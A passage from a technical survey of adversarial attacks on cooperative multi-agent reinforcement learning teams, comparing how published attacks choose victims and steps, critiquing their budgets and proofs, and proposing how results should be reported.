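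Standen and colleagues compared attacks at three rates, about 25, 50 and 75% of the steps, which makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 scenarios. They had set the thresholds using unattacked episodes, but the attacks changed the situations the agents met and therefore the scores, so the actual rates drifted. They therefore sorted the finished episodes by how often they had been attacked. An attacker can't use this rule to attack an exact number of steps.

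The rival attacks used six timing rules designed for single agents, including the 2017 rule. They altered random messages and used the untargeted loss. Standen and colleagues extended each rule to teams by attacking the agent with the highest value. The table shows the results on the large road network with shared observations, when the attack ran at about a quarter of the steps.

| How the attacker chooses the car and the step | Victim's action changed | Collisions | Reward |
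|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.14 | −28.2 |
| Gradient score, weighted loss | 99% | 13.55 | −169.8 |
| Gradient score, maximum loss | 99% | 11.94 | −152.2 |
| Gap between highest and lowest Q-value (2017 rule) | 96% | 8.08 | −110.5 |
| Size of the highest Q-value | 100% | 3.75 | −68.8 |
| Ratio of highest to lowest Q-value | 100% | 0.17 | −29.1 |
| Skew of the Q-values | 100% | 0.15 | −28.5 |

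Every rule changed the victim's action nearly every time it attacked, but the number of collisions ranged from 0.15 to 13.55, so collisions on this task depend almost entirely on which car is attacked and when. The budget is very small. With 20 cars on the road, altering one of them at a quarter of the steps gives F ≈ 0.0125 (more when fewer cars are present).

A second comparison supports this. When Standen and colleagues kept their method but replaced the weighted loss with the untargeted one, the reward fell only to −31, compared with −170 under the weighted loss. Cars can only stop or go, so both losses push the victim towards the same wrong action. The difference must therefore come mostly from which agents the attacker chose and when it attacked them, which fits the untargeted score's tendency to pick undecided agents.

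In the conference abstract of the same work, Standen and colleagues report that their attack beat its rivals in half of the thirty scenarios, by an average of 42%. That average excludes the other half, where a rival did as well or better, and the results varied widely between tasks. On the large road network at the lowest rate, the weighted version pushed the reward 54% further below zero than the best rival did. In the hunt that allows diagonal moves, with shared observations and the highest rate, it left the team with about 14% less reward than the best rival did. The attack has two versions, one for each new loss, and neither was stronger everywhere, so an attacker would have to know in advance which to use.

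Most of the successes were against teams that shared observations. Judging by the published average rewards, one of the two versions did the most damage in 11 of the 15 scenarios with such teams, but in only about five of 15 against RIAL, and in two of those the team lost less than a point. On the large road network, the gradient-based attacks changed a RIAL car's action in at most 2% of attacked steps.

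RIAL's four messages are pairs of numbers, each 1 or −1, so any two messages are at least 2 apart. A change of length 1 can move a message at most halfway to its nearest neighbour. Standen and colleagues point out that a receiver could replace any altered message with the nearest valid one, which would undo small changes. The attacker could then only substitute whole messages. They did not test this defence.

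Choosing messages by gradient score did at least as much damage as choosing them at random in 29 of the 30 scenarios, but the gain was often small. On the large road network at the lowest rate, for example, the reward was −170 with messages chosen by score and −164 with random ones. No test isolated the effect of the choice of victim. All the rival rules also picked a new victim at each attacked step, and Standen and colleagues did not try attacking one fixed agent throughout. Neither this work nor AdapAM measures how much an attacker gains by switching victims.

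### Attacked teams that did better

Some attacks helped the team. In the navigation game, the team with shared observations earned 1.56 without an attack and about 2.0 under most of the rules when a quarter of its steps were attacked. The RIAL team earned 0.68 without an attack and up to 1.38 with one. Under attack, it also got more agents to the goal, an average of 2.43 out of three instead of 1.85.

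An attack should not raise a well-trained team's reward. Standen and colleagues assume that each agent's Q-values accurately give the future reward of its actions. If so, the action with the highest Q-value is the best one available, and forcing another can never raise the expected reward. Since the attack did raise it, at least some Q-values must have been wrong. Standen and colleagues attribute the improvement to local optima, meaning training had settled on behaviour that no small adjustment could improve, although much better behaviour existed. An occasional forced mistake might, for instance, free an agent stuck wandering in the wrong part of the map.

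The assumption matters to the attack as well as to the team. The maximum and weighted losses rank actions by their Q-values, so if an agent's Q-values are wrong, the action ranked worst may be harmless or even useful. The same error affects the gradient score's choice of victim and step. AdapAM is less affected because it learns from the reward the team actually lost. However, it must play many games against the team, which the gradient score avoids.

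The improvement also affects how to interpret any measure of damage. A RIAL team that brings fewer than two of its three agents to the goal is already performing poorly, so a modest fall in its reward is weak evidence of how a competent team would cope. Attacks at higher rates did hurt both navigation teams. With about three quarters of the steps attacked, the most damaging rules cut the reward to 0.48 for the team that shared observations and to about zero for the RIAL team.

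### One agent per step, many agents per episode

Both attacks alter one agent at a time, but neither limits how many different agents it alters before the episode ends.

| | AdapAM | Message attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents altered at one step | 1 | 1 at most |
| Different agents altered over an episode | no limit | no limit |
| Attacked steps | all of them in the main tests | set indirectly by a threshold, about 25 to 75% |
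| Size of each change | kept small by the search | length of at most 1 |
| What the attacker must be able to reach | every agent's observations, and the full state | every agent's incoming messages and network |

In an 8m battle of about 27 steps, an attacker that picked a Marine at random at each step would alter about 7.8 of the eight Marines on average. With only four attacked steps, it would still alter 3.3. F is the same whether the attacker alters one Marine 27 times or spreads the 27 changes over the whole team. In practice, altering one Marine takes one faulty sensor or one hacked machine, while altering all eight takes a way into each of them. "One agent at a time" therefore describes how many agents misbehave at any moment, but the adversary may need to be able to compromise the whole team.

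An attacker that keeps the same victim can also plan its false inputs as a sequence. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AAT, an attack that takes the target as given and focuses on how successive changes fit together. A transformer produces each false observation from the recent history of states, actions and earlier changes. It uses history windows of several lengths, so that a change can both cause an immediate mistake and continue a longer plan. In the black-box version, the attacker trains a substitute for the target network, much as AdapAM does.

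In tests on Atari games, simulated control tasks and football, He and colleagues report that AAT did about 3% better than an existing attack that also learns from reward. If false inputs work best as a connected sequence, changing victims has a drawback, because the new victim has not received such a sequence and the old one can recover. AdapAM can take this into account in training because it values each choice by what follows, whereas the message attack cannot because it calculates its scores afresh at every step. AAT's small gain suggests that the drawback may be modest, at least for an agent acting alone.

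## Finding the most vulnerable members of a large team

The largest trained team in the experiments described so far had 27 Marines, few enough for AdapAM's network to give each Marine its own probability of being the next victim. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, released in September 2025 and presented in revised form at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Li, Mao and colleagues studied how an attacker should choose its victims in teams of 50 to 400 agents. Their attacker picks a group of agents at the start of an episode and controls them until it ends.

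### How the number of groups grows

An attacker that can compromise k agents in a team of n has n! / (k!(n − k)!) groups to choose from. There are 53,130 groups of five Marines on the 25m map, about 4.4 billion groups of eight agents in a team of 64, and about 1.5 × 10^42 groups of 72 in a team of 144. Li and colleagues give the example of 100 agents in a team of 1,000, for which there are about 6 × 10^139 groups.

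Each group also needs its own attacker, which takes about 1.6 hours to train for a team of 64. Testing all 4.4 billion groups of eight one after another would take about 800,000 years.

Li and colleagues also prove that choosing the most damaging k agents is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The proof starts from one of these problems, maximum coverage. The task is to pick k sets from several overlapping ones so that together they contain as many different items as possible. Li and colleagues turn each set into an agent and each item into a point of team reward. Compromising an agent removes the points in its set, so the most damaging k agents correspond to the k sets that cover the most items.

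The result is about the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that choosing which taxis or soldiers to attack in a particular simulator is hard. It matters less when few agents are compromised, because with k fixed at 4 the number of possible groups grows only about as fast as n^4. It also doesn't cover training the attacking policies, since a compromised agent's damage is known in advance in the constructed games.

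### Separating the choice of agents from their behaviour

The attacker's problem has two levels:

minimise over groups K of k agents [ minimise over attacking policies π_α of J(π_α, π_β) ],

where J is the team's expected reward and π_β is the trained policy that the other agents keep following. The upper level selects the group, and the lower level learns the worst behaviour for it. The upper level cannot compare two groups without the lower level's answer for each.

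Both levels use a mean-field summary of the team. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to statistical physics, where researchers describe a large number of similar particles by their overall distribution. Here, each agent responds to its own local state, the share of the team in each state, and the share taking each action. With 144 agents and ten actions each, there are 10^144 joint actions, but the summary of actions is ten numbers.

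If all agents were interchangeable, none could be more vulnerable than another. Li and colleagues reply that agents in a real team start in different places and interact with different neighbours, so the summary can be a useful approximation even though the agents differ.

To avoid training a policy for every group, they use a result from optimisation called the Fenchel–Rockafellar transform, which can replace a search for the worst case with a formula. Suppose that an attacker wants to lower 3x − 2y and can shift x and y by at most 0.1 each. The best attack lowers x and raises y by 0.1, which reduces the total by 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. The formula here is the size of the allowed change times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

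In the attack, the coefficients are Q-values and the allowed change is the attacker's influence on the agents' behaviour. The method trains a network V_i to predict agent i's future reward under the worst attack. Its training target is

r + γV_i(next state) − (ε_i + ξ + ε_i ξ) ‖Q_i‖.

Here ε_i is 1 if the attacker fully controls agent i and 0 if it doesn't, and ξ is the compromised share of the team. ‖Q_i‖ measures the size of agent i's Q-values, which is the sum of their absolute values for the kind of limit used in the main tests. The subtracted term lowers the prediction more when the agent is compromised and when more of its teammates are, with an extra reduction when both are true. With 32 of 64 agents compromised, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 for a compromised agent and 0.5 for the others.

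The network learns from 100 recorded episodes of normal play. It can then estimate the damage from compromising any group of agents almost instantly, and the attacker trains an attacking policy only for the group it selects.

Li and colleagues claim that this separation preserves the best solution to the original problem, but the derivation has gaps. It treats the Q-values as fixed, although an attack changes the situations the team meets. The revised version states this assumption. The derivation also ignores that an agent's action probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose one agent has three actions with Q-values of 5, 4 and 0, and another has three actions that are all worth 10. Forcing the worst action lowers the first agent's Q-value by up to 5 points and the second's by none. Yet the formula gives a penalty of 9 for the first and 30 for the second. The published algorithm estimates the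 penalty with a gradient search, so its rankings may differ from the formula's.

The best evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Li and colleagues trained real attacks for a range of groups, and the results correlated with the network's predictions at 0.97 in a simulated battle and 0.91 in a taxi simulation. This is close to the test that was missing for RTCA and c-MBA. If the groups differed in size, though, part of the correlation would come from size alone.

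### Adding agents one at a time

The attacker builds its group in k rounds, adding one agent per round. The reward for each choice is the resulting drop in the average of V_i over the whole team. These drops add up to the total predicted damage.

The greedy selector tries every remaining agent in each round and keeps the one that causes the largest drop. Choosing 72 agents from a team of 144 this way takes 7,812 evaluations. The learned selector uses Q-learning to estimate the value of each choice once the rest of the group has been chosen, so it can accept a smaller drop now for a larger one later.

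The same network gives each agent a vulnerability score,

V_i(ε_i = 0, ξ = 0) − V_i(ε_i = 1, ξ = 0),

which is the predicted loss when the attacker takes control of agent i. In a battle that begins with 64 soldiers in an 8 × 8 block, the highest scores belonged to soldiers on the side facing the enemy, who fight more and earn more reward. Among 100 taxis on a 10 × 10 map, they belonged to taxis near the centre, where most ride requests occur. Li and colleagues suggest that operators could monitor and protect such agents first.

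Agents with larger Q-values receive larger penalties, so the score probably favours agents with high expected rewards. That works in a battle where the soldiers at the front earn the most. If the team records rewards separately for each agent, the score might undervalue an agent that earns little itself but makes its teammates more effective, such as a healer.

### Results on three kinds of team

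Li and colleagues tested the selectors in three simulated environments. In Battle, an army of 64 or 144 trained agents fights another army on a grid. In Taxi, 50 or 100 trained taxis try to match the supply in each zone to the demand. In Vicsek, a model of flocking, 100 or 400 agents each turn towards their neighbours' direction of travel. These agents follow fixed rules instead of a trained policy, so Li and colleagues estimated a value function from recordings of the flock.

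Li and colleagues compared their selectors with random choice and four other methods. Degree centrality picks the agents that can observe the most others. Bi-level reinforcement learning trains a selector that receives a reward only after it has chosen the whole group and the group's attack has been trained. RTCA uses differential evolution, as in the StarCraft tests. PIANO comes from research on spreading opinions through social networks and uses a graph network to choose people. Li and colleagues had to adapt it by linking agents that can see each other and judging each group by what happens when its agents act at random.

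The table shows the average over five training runs. A stronger attack gives a lower score in Battle and Taxi but a higher score in Vicsek. "Best rival" is the strongest of the four methods other than random choice.

| Team | Compromised | Random | Best rival | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, 64 | 8 (12.5%) | 298 | 295 | 288 | 282 |
| Battle, 64 | 16 (25%) | 97 | 81 | 72 | 78 |
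| Battle, 64 | 32 (50%) | −153 | −198 | −214 | −930 |
| Battle, 144 | 18 (12.5%) | 731 | 650 | 611 | 505 |
| Battle, 144 | 36 (25%) | 250 | 131 | 86 | 86 |
| Battle, 144 | 72 (50%) | −1,809 | −2,354 | −2,580 | −2,838 |
| Taxi, 50 | 4 (8%) | 34 | 16 | 10 | 12 |
| Taxi, 50 | 16 (32%) | 110 | 79 | 55 | 65 |
| Taxi, 50 | 25 (50%) | 503 | 434 | 321 | 300 |
| Taxi, 50 | 36 (72%) | 617 | 517 | 464 | 366 |
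| Taxi, 100 | 4 (4%) | 34 | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Taxi, 100 | 16 (16%) | 172 | 141 | 154 | 187 |
| Taxi, 100 | 36 (36%) | 884 | 794 | 770 | 652 |
| Taxi, 100 | 50 (50%) | 939 | 724 | 606 | 572 |
| Vicsek, 100 | 20 (20%) | −227 | −221 | −168 | −184 |
| Vicsek, 100 | 35 (35%) | −160 | −129 | −114 | −94 |
| Vicsek, 100 | 50 (50%) | −97 | −83 | −71 | −76 |
| Vicsek, 400 | 80 (20%) | −884 | −780 | −711 | −660 |
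| Vicsek, 400 | 140 (35%) | −480 | −410 | −391 | −303 |
| Vicsek, 400 | 200 (50%) | −295 | −288 | −256 | −276 |

The two rows with exactly half the taxis compromised come from a separate set of tests. In 17 of the other 18 rows, at least one of the two selectors beat every rival. The exception was 16 taxis out of 100, where the learned selector did worse than random choice. The score of −930 for 32 soldiers out of 64 is so far from the others in its row that a digit may be wrong, so the greedy selector's −214 is a safer guide there.

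In Battle, the number of compromised agents mattered more than their identity. Compromising eight well-chosen soldiers out of 64 lowered the score by about 17 points more than compromising eight random ones, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Compromising another eight random soldiers lowered it by about 200. Selection made a bigger difference in the army of 144, where 18 well-chosen soldiers did about as much damage as 26 random ones would, assuming damage rises evenly between the tested group sizes.

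The size of the damage is hard to judge, partly because Li and colleagues don't give the score of a team under no attack, so readers can't calculate how much performance was lost. The Taxi scores also rise as the attacker takes over more taxis, although lower scores are supposed to mean stronger attacks. With four random taxis compromised, the score is 34 in both team sizes, which suggests that it depends more on the number of compromised taxis than on the whole team's performance. The Taxi scores can therefore be used to rank compromised groups of the same size, but not to measure how damage grows with group size.

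The comparison also omits the obvious baseline of attacking the front column. The vulnerability map for Battle highlights the soldiers facing the enemy, and the front column of an 8 × 8 block contains exactly eight soldiers. Testing that column would have shown whether the learned network improves on common sense.

### When greedy selection is sound

A greedy attacker achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the most damage possible with k agents if two conditions hold. Adding an agent must never reduce the damage, and the damage must have diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that an agent adds no more damage to a group than it would to any smaller group within it.

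The games in the NP-hardness proof satisfy this condition. Suppose a team has six tasks worth one point each, and the attacker can compromise two of its four agents. Agents 1 and 2 both control tasks 1 to 4, Agent 3 controls tasks 1, 2 and 5, and Agent 4 controls tasks 3, 4 and 6. Greedy selection takes Agent 1, which removes four points, and then Agent 3, for a total of five. Compromising Agents 3 and 4 would remove all six. Greedy selection is therefore suboptimal in the kind of game used to prove the problem hard, but it still does reasonably well.

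The guarantee weakens when compromising several agents together does more damage than the sum of compromising each one alone. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization* measures this effect with the submodularity ratio γ, which Das and Kempe introduced in 2011.

*Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) compares the total extra damage from adding several agents separately with the extra damage from adding them all at once. γ is the lowest ratio of the first to the second, capped at 1, and a value of 1 means diminishing returns throughout. According to *Robust Maximization of Non-Submodular Objectives* (2018), greedy selection achieves at least a share 1 − e^(−γ) of the best result.

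For example, suppose the team loses 2 points if only Agent 1 or only Agent 2 is compromised, 10 points if both are, and 3 more whenever Agent 3 is. Then γ = (2 + 2)/10 = 0.4, and the guarantee falls to 33%. If two agents can be compromised, greedy selection picks Agent 3 and one of the others, and the team loses 5 points instead of 10. If Agents 1 and 2 can cover for each other completely, compromising either one alone does no damage, so γ is 0 and there is no guarantee. The same kind of dependence made the greedy search fail in the three-agent illustration.

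The Battle results give a rough test of the condition. With diminishing returns, compromising each extra random soldier should on average add no more damage than compromising the one before. In the army of 144, each extra compromised soldier lowered the score by about 27 points between 18 and 36, but by about 57 points between 36 and 72. That gap is much larger than the variation between runs, so damage in this battle is not submodular and the 63% guarantee doesn't apply.

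### Groups that receive the same score

Even where the condition holds, the guarantee would cover only the damage predicted by the network, which the greedy selector uses as its measure. The prediction for agent i depends on its own starting position, the team's starting distribution, whether agent i is compromised, and the share of the team that is compromised, but not on which teammates are compromised.

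This has a surprising consequence. For a group of k agents, the team's total predicted value is

Σ_i V_i(0, k/n) − Σ_{i in the group} d_i, with d_i = V_i(0, k/n) − V_i(1, k/n).

The two numbers in brackets are ε_i and ξ. The first sum is the same for every group of size k, so the best group consists of the k agents with the largest d_i, which the attacker could find by sorting. The score leaves out the overlap between agents that makes the original problem NP-hard. In the game with six tasks, a score of this kind would rank Agents 1 and 2 highest, although they control the same four tasks and removing both loses the team only four points. The claim that the method preserves the best solution therefore can't hold in general.

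Li and colleagues map the value that teammates lose when one marked soldier is compromised. The soldiers in its row lose the most, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the network captures how agents depend on one another. By the formula, however, the map would look the same whichever soldier was compromised. Unless the implementation gives the network more information than the formula does, the map shows only which agents lose value when some teammate fails.

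Li and colleagues attribute the learned selector's advantage to its ability to account for later choices and for how agents influence one another. The learned selector beat the greedy one in 10 of the 18 main tests. With the largest groups, it won all four tests in Battle and Taxi but lost both in Vicsek. With the smallest groups, it won four of six. Under this score, planning ahead can help only if the ranking of agents changes as the compromised share grows.

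### A limit on agents but not on steps

The attack does not limit the number of attacked steps. In the main tests, the attacker controls its group at every step, so F equals the compromised share of the team. It ranges from 0.04 (four taxis out of 100) to 0.72 (36 agents out of 50). A dense attack on one Marine on the 25m map also has an F of 0.04.

The tests with partial control come closest to varying the attacked steps. In these tests, a compromised agent follows the attacker's policy with probability ε and its own policy otherwise, so F is on average ε times the compromised share. The attacker doesn't choose which steps it controls. With 72 of 144 soldiers compromised by the learned selector, the score was −152 at ε = 0.3, −244 at 0.5 and −406 at 0.7, compared with −2,838 under full control. The army seems to keep much of its strength when compromised soldiers still make 30% of their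 own decisions.

At ε = 0.3, the greedy selector scored 40, a weaker attack than three of its rivals, although Li and colleagues describe both selectors as consistently better. The learned selector beat the greedy one in 13 of the 14 tests in this set, all of which compromised half the team.

Two papers from 2026 address related questions. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains teams against selected faults, so that the agents practise for the failures that matter most. For teams with safety limits, *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* derives an upper bound on the safety cost an attack can cause, which depends on the number of compromised agents and how far the attacker may alter their observations. An operator can use such a bound to judge how bad an attack through a given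 number of agents could be, but not to decide which agents to protect.

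## The reported budgets on one scale

Li and colleagues limit the number of compromised agents, the Wolfpack attack limits the number of attacked steps, and Hu and Zhang penalize each changed action. All three can be measured in agent-steps, and F adjusts for team size and battle length. The table gives both measures for the main attacks on QMIX teams in simulated StarCraft battles.

"Learned" is Hu and Zhang's attack, averaged over the three training runs they report. SKKA is Yang and colleagues' window search, AdapAM is Chen and colleagues' attack, which can pick a new victim at every step, and RTCA is Zhou and Liu's search for critical agents. The 2020 attack is Lin and colleagues' attack on a Stalker's observations.

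| Map | Attack | Access, what it alters | Agents | Attacked steps / battle length | Agent-steps | F | Wins before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | Learned, a Stalker | black-box, actions | 1 of 5 | 11.3 / 119.6 | 11.3 | 0.019 | 97.5% → 0.4–0.5% |
| 2s3z | Learned, probably a Zealot | black-box, actions | 1 of 5 | 22.7 / 44.8 | 22.7 | 0.101 | 97.5% → 0% |
| 2s3z | SKKA | white-box, actions | 5 of 5 | 7 / 50.9 | 35 | 0.137 | 97.9% → 0% |
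| 2s3z | SKKA | white-box, actions | 2 of 5 | 7 / 55.5 | 14 | 0.050 | 97.9% → 24% |
| 2s3z | Wolfpack | white-box, actions | 1 or 2 per step | 8 / not reported | at most 14 | not reported | 98.0% → 39.8% |
| 2s3z | 2020 attack | white-box, observations | 1 of 5 | every step | 1 per step | 0.2 | 98.9% → 0% |
| 2s3z | RTCA | white-box, observations | 1 per step | every step | 1 per step | 0.2 | 97% → 52% |
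| 3m | Learned | black-box, actions | 1 of 3 | 4.3 / 23.2 | 4.3 | 0.062 | 97.2% → 0% |
| 3m | SKKA | white-box, actions | 1 of 3 | 4 / 22.9 | 4 | 0.058 | 99.3% → 27% |
| 8m | Learned | black-box, actions | 1 of 8 | 6.4 / 26.9 | 6.4 | 0.030 | 87.9% → 0.1–0.2% |
| 8m | Wolfpack | white-box, actions | 1 or 3 per step | 4 / not reported | at most 10 | not reported | 97.6% → 11.4% |
| 8m | AdapAM | black-box, observations | 1 per step | every step | 1 per step | 0.125 | 100% → 0% |
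| 1c3s5z | Learned, the Colossus | black-box, actions | 1 of 9 | 4.1 / 44.7 | 4.1 | 0.010 | 99.5% → 0–0.1% |
| 1c3s5z | Wolfpack | white-box, actions | 1 or 4 per step | 8 / not reported | at most 26 | not reported | 99.1% → 59.2% |
| 25m | Learned | black-box, actions | 5 of 25 | 3.5–4.1 each / 58.1 | 18.6 | 0.013 | 98.4% → 16–19% |
| 25m | SKKA | white-box, actions | 10 of 25 | 4 / 31.1 | 40 | 0.051 | 99.5% → 0% |

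The learned attack counts as black-box because its algorithm uses the agents' networks only to look up the action each agent would have taken, which an attacker could also learn by querying the agents. Two sets of results don't fit the table because Li and colleagues give no unattacked score for their large teams, and Standen and colleagues measured reward and collisions instead of wins.

Every observation attack in the table runs at every step, so the table's only evidence that a few attacked steps are enough to defeat a team comes from attacks that replace actions directly.

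### Two attacks on 2s3z

The learned attack and SKKA both replace actions, and on 2s3z both took a team that won about 98% of its battles to almost no wins. The learned attack changed 11.3 of one Stalker's actions in battles of 119.6 steps, so

F = 11.3 / (5 × 119.6) = 0.019.

SKKA controlled all five agents for 7 steps in battles of 50.9 steps, so

F = (5 × 7) / (5 × 50.9) = 0.137.

SKKA interfered about 7.3 times as much as the learned attack by F, but only 3.1 times as much by attacked agent-steps (35 against 11.3). The remaining factor of about 2.35 is the ratio of the two battle lengths. Under the learned attack the team ran out of time, and each extra step added five agent-steps to the denominator of F without requiring more attacks. Dividing both counts by the 5 × 44.8 = 224 agent-steps of an unattacked battle would give 0.156 for SKKA and 0.050 for the learned attack. The 44.8 comes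 from Yang and colleagues' team, because Hu and Zhang don't report the length of their unattacked battles.

The factor of 3.1 also somewhat overstates the budget SKKA needs, because attacking the whole team was not its most efficient option. When SKKA attacked two agents with 14 agent-steps, the team won 24% of the time. The learned attack did much better with a similar budget of 11.3 agent-steps. One likely reason is that SKKA always forces the lowest-Q action, a restriction that also limited Hu and Zhang's fixed-action attacker on this Stalker.

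### Battle lengths and dead units

Battle length distorts F even within one experiment. Hu and Zhang's attack on the probable Zealot took twice as many changes as the one on the Stalker, but its F is more than five times as high, because the team lost in about 45 steps instead of 120. When they attacked both units together with λ = 0.5, the three training runs made 17.7, 19.0 and 19.9 changes, and each left the team winning less than 1% of its battles. The battles lasted 81, 48 and 44 steps, which gives F values of 0.044, 0.079 and 0.091. The lowest F is less than half the highest, although that run made only 11% fewer changes. For a similar number of changes, F is therefore lower when an attack leaves the team stalling than when it gets the team killed quickly.

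Counting units after they die inflates the denominator further. For example, if the Stalker survived to the end of the 2s3z battles of 119.6 steps and its four teammates died at about step 45, the team would have had about 119.6 + 4 × 45 = 300 living agent-steps, not 598. The attacker would then have altered 3.8% of them instead of 1.9%. SKKA's share would rise too. Its battles ended well before the 120-step limit, so all five units must have died in the ones the team lost. Neither experiment reports when units died, so this correction can't be calculated from the published numbers.

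### Changed actions and disturbed inputs

An attack's F value can depend heavily on what the experimenter counts. In the interaction-breaking tests by Lee, Kang and colleagues on 8m, the attacker replaced about one agent's action per step on average and hid part of every agent's observation at every step. F is about 0.125 if we count replaced actions and 1 if we count disturbed observations.

Converting one count into the other requires knowing how often a disturbed input changed the agent's action, which neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhou and Liu report. That rate varies too much to guess safely. For example, if the message attack on Standen and colleagues' large road network hit 25 steps of a 100-step episode, it would change about 25 actions when the cars share observations, but at most 0.5 on average when they use RIAL's fixed messages.

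Many observation attacks also limit the change to any number in the input to a maximum ε, which F does not include. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* plots the team's return against ε, which does not show how many agent-steps were attacked. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports ε and the number of compromised agents as separate budgets. On a simulated running robot, the reward stayed fairly stable as ε changed, while adding compromised agents generally raised the safety cost more than raising ε did. Converting one budget into the other at a fixed rate would therefore be misleading, so a table needs a column for each.

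Lee, Kang and colleagues use another unit, the number of observation entries hidden from each agent. Training worked best at a middle value. Hiding too few entries let the agents coordinate as before, and hiding too many kept them from learning.

### Averages and hard limits

Hu and Zhang's budget of 11.3 is an average over 1,000 battles, SKKA's 35 is a fixed allowance, and the Wolfpack attack's 14 is a maximum that it may not reach, because a battle can end before the second attack begins.

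The learned attack averages 11.3 changes per battle, so by Markov's inequality at most 11.3/35, or 32%, of its battles can have 35 or more. The true share is probably far lower, but Hu and Zhang's tables don't give a tighter bound. The spread matters for their example of a spy who must not act up too often. A team that expels a member after its tenth wrong action needs to know how many battles go past ten, which can't be worked out from the average.

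### Different teams under the same name

"QMIX on 2s3z" refers to a different set of trained networks in each study. The teams all win between 97% and 99% of games when unattacked, but they may respond differently to attack.

Yang and colleagues and Hu and Zhang both used the 2017 timing rule to attack a single agent on 2s3z. With budgets of 13 to 15 agent-steps, their teams' win rates ranged from 7% to 78%. Yang and colleagues' team won 78% of the time with 13 attacked steps in battles of 52 steps. Hu and Zhang's team won 51% when the attacker changed 12.7 of a Stalker's actions in battles of 57 steps, and 7% when it changed 15.1 actions of an agent that was probably a Zealot. Part of the difference may come from the rule itself, since Yang and colleagues averaged the gap in action probabilities over the team. They also don't say which agent they attacked.

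Results also vary between training runs within one study. Lee, Hwang and colleagues report that QMIX teams won 11.4% of battles on 8m under the Wolfpack attack, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points over five random seeds. A win rate cannot fall below zero, so a deviation larger than the average means that at least one run did much better than the rest. Hu and Zhang trained their attackers several times but give one unattacked win rate per map, which suggests that they attacked a single team on each. Their figure of four changes for the Colossus may reflect that team more than QMIX in general.

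### What the attacker spends before the battle

F covers only the test battle, so it excludes the attacker's preparation, such as recording SKKA's 10,000 games or building AdapAM's imitations of the agents' networks, and usually tuning as well. Hu and Zhang trained each attacker with the same settings as the team, repeated this for different values of λ, and selected those that lowered the win rate significantly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tried four values each for the number of Wolfpack attacks, their length and the temperature that controls their timing. A full grid has 64 combinations, not counting the choice of how many helpers to attack.

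The training an attacker needs has no natural conversion into agent-steps. A small F can come from a lot of practice, and an attacker that cannot practise against the target team, or a similarly trained one, may need a much larger budget. But an attacker can train once and reuse the result in every battle against the same team.

### An upper bound is not the minimum

Let b*(w) be the fewest agent-steps with which any attacker could hold a given team to a win rate of w. If an experiment reaches w with b agent-steps, then b*(w) ≤ b for that team, up to sampling error, but a smaller budget might also be enough. Each "fewest steps" figure in the table is therefore an upper bound on b*(w).

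The bounds can be loose. From the fixed-action attacker's result alone, one would conclude that 33 changes to the Stalker of 2s3z are not enough to beat the team reliably, but the learned attack did it with 11. Giving the attacker a second victim cannot raise b*, because the attacker can leave that victim alone. Yet in the same table, the reported number of changes that brought wins below 1% rose from about 11 with the Stalker to between 18 and 20 with both units. Hu and Zhang's attacker minimises reward plus a penalty, not the number of changes needed to win, so it may not find the smallest such number.

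A lower bound takes a different kind of experiment, one that rules out every attack of a given size. This is feasible for very small budgets on the smallest map. A Marine on 3m has at most eight useful actions (four moves, stopping, and three enemies to shoot), which leaves seven alternatives to the intended one. In a battle of 23 steps, there are 3 × 23 = 69 agent-steps, so

- one change can happen in 69 × 7 = 483 ways,
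- two changes in about 115,000 ways, and
- four changes in about 2 billion ways.

An experimenter could replay the battle with each possible change and each possible pair of changes. If the team still won every time, the minimum for that battle would be at least three changes, and the learned attack gives an upper bound of about four. Battles vary slightly from run to run, so each plan would need several replays, and an attacker that reacts to events could still do better than any fixed plan. For the larger maps, the gap between the number of changes attackers have used and the minimum they need is still unknown.

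### What a comparable report would state

*RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark for attacks and defences in reinforcement learning, comes closest to setting a standard budget. It tests agents trained with three common single-agent methods (DQN, PPO and SAC) at the same five perturbation sizes, from 0 to 0.05, with 600 episodes for each combination of agent, attack and defence. Its score is the area under the curve of return against perturbation size, divided by the unattacked return, so 1 means the attack did no harm. There seems to be no equivalent standard for agent-steps in cooperative teams.

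The score carries over easily. For a team with an unattacked win rate of w₀ and a largest tested budget of B agent-steps, it would be

S = (1 / (B w₀)) ∫ w(b) db, for b from 0 to B,

where w(b) is the win rate against an attack of b agent-steps. Yang and colleagues' results on 2s3z are detailed enough to try it with B = 35 and straight lines between the tested points. When SKKA attacks all five agents for up to seven steps, S is 0.47. When it keeps the seven-step window and varies the number of agents instead, S is 0.30. The team is the same in both cases, so a benchmark would have to use the strongest attack available at each budget, or the score would depend on how the attacker happened to spend it.

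A report that others could compare with their own would give:

- the number of changed actions per battle, as an average and as a maximum, and separately the number of disturbed inputs and the limit on their size;
- the number of different agents altered over the whole battle;
- battle lengths with and without the attack, and the number of living agent-steps;
- win rate and reward at a fixed set of budgets, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 agent-steps;
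- the result of a simple reference attack with the same budget on the same team;
- results for several separately trained teams, with their networks published so that others can attack them;
- the games the attacker played in preparation, the settings it tried, and what it could read.

In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks*, one attack that uses no information about its target struggled to beat random noise of the same size on three StarCraft maps, including 10m_vs_11m and 27m_vs_30m. Without the random noise as a reference, a reader would have credited the method with damage that came mostly from the budget.

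## Whether damage grows smoothly or abruptly with more compromised agents

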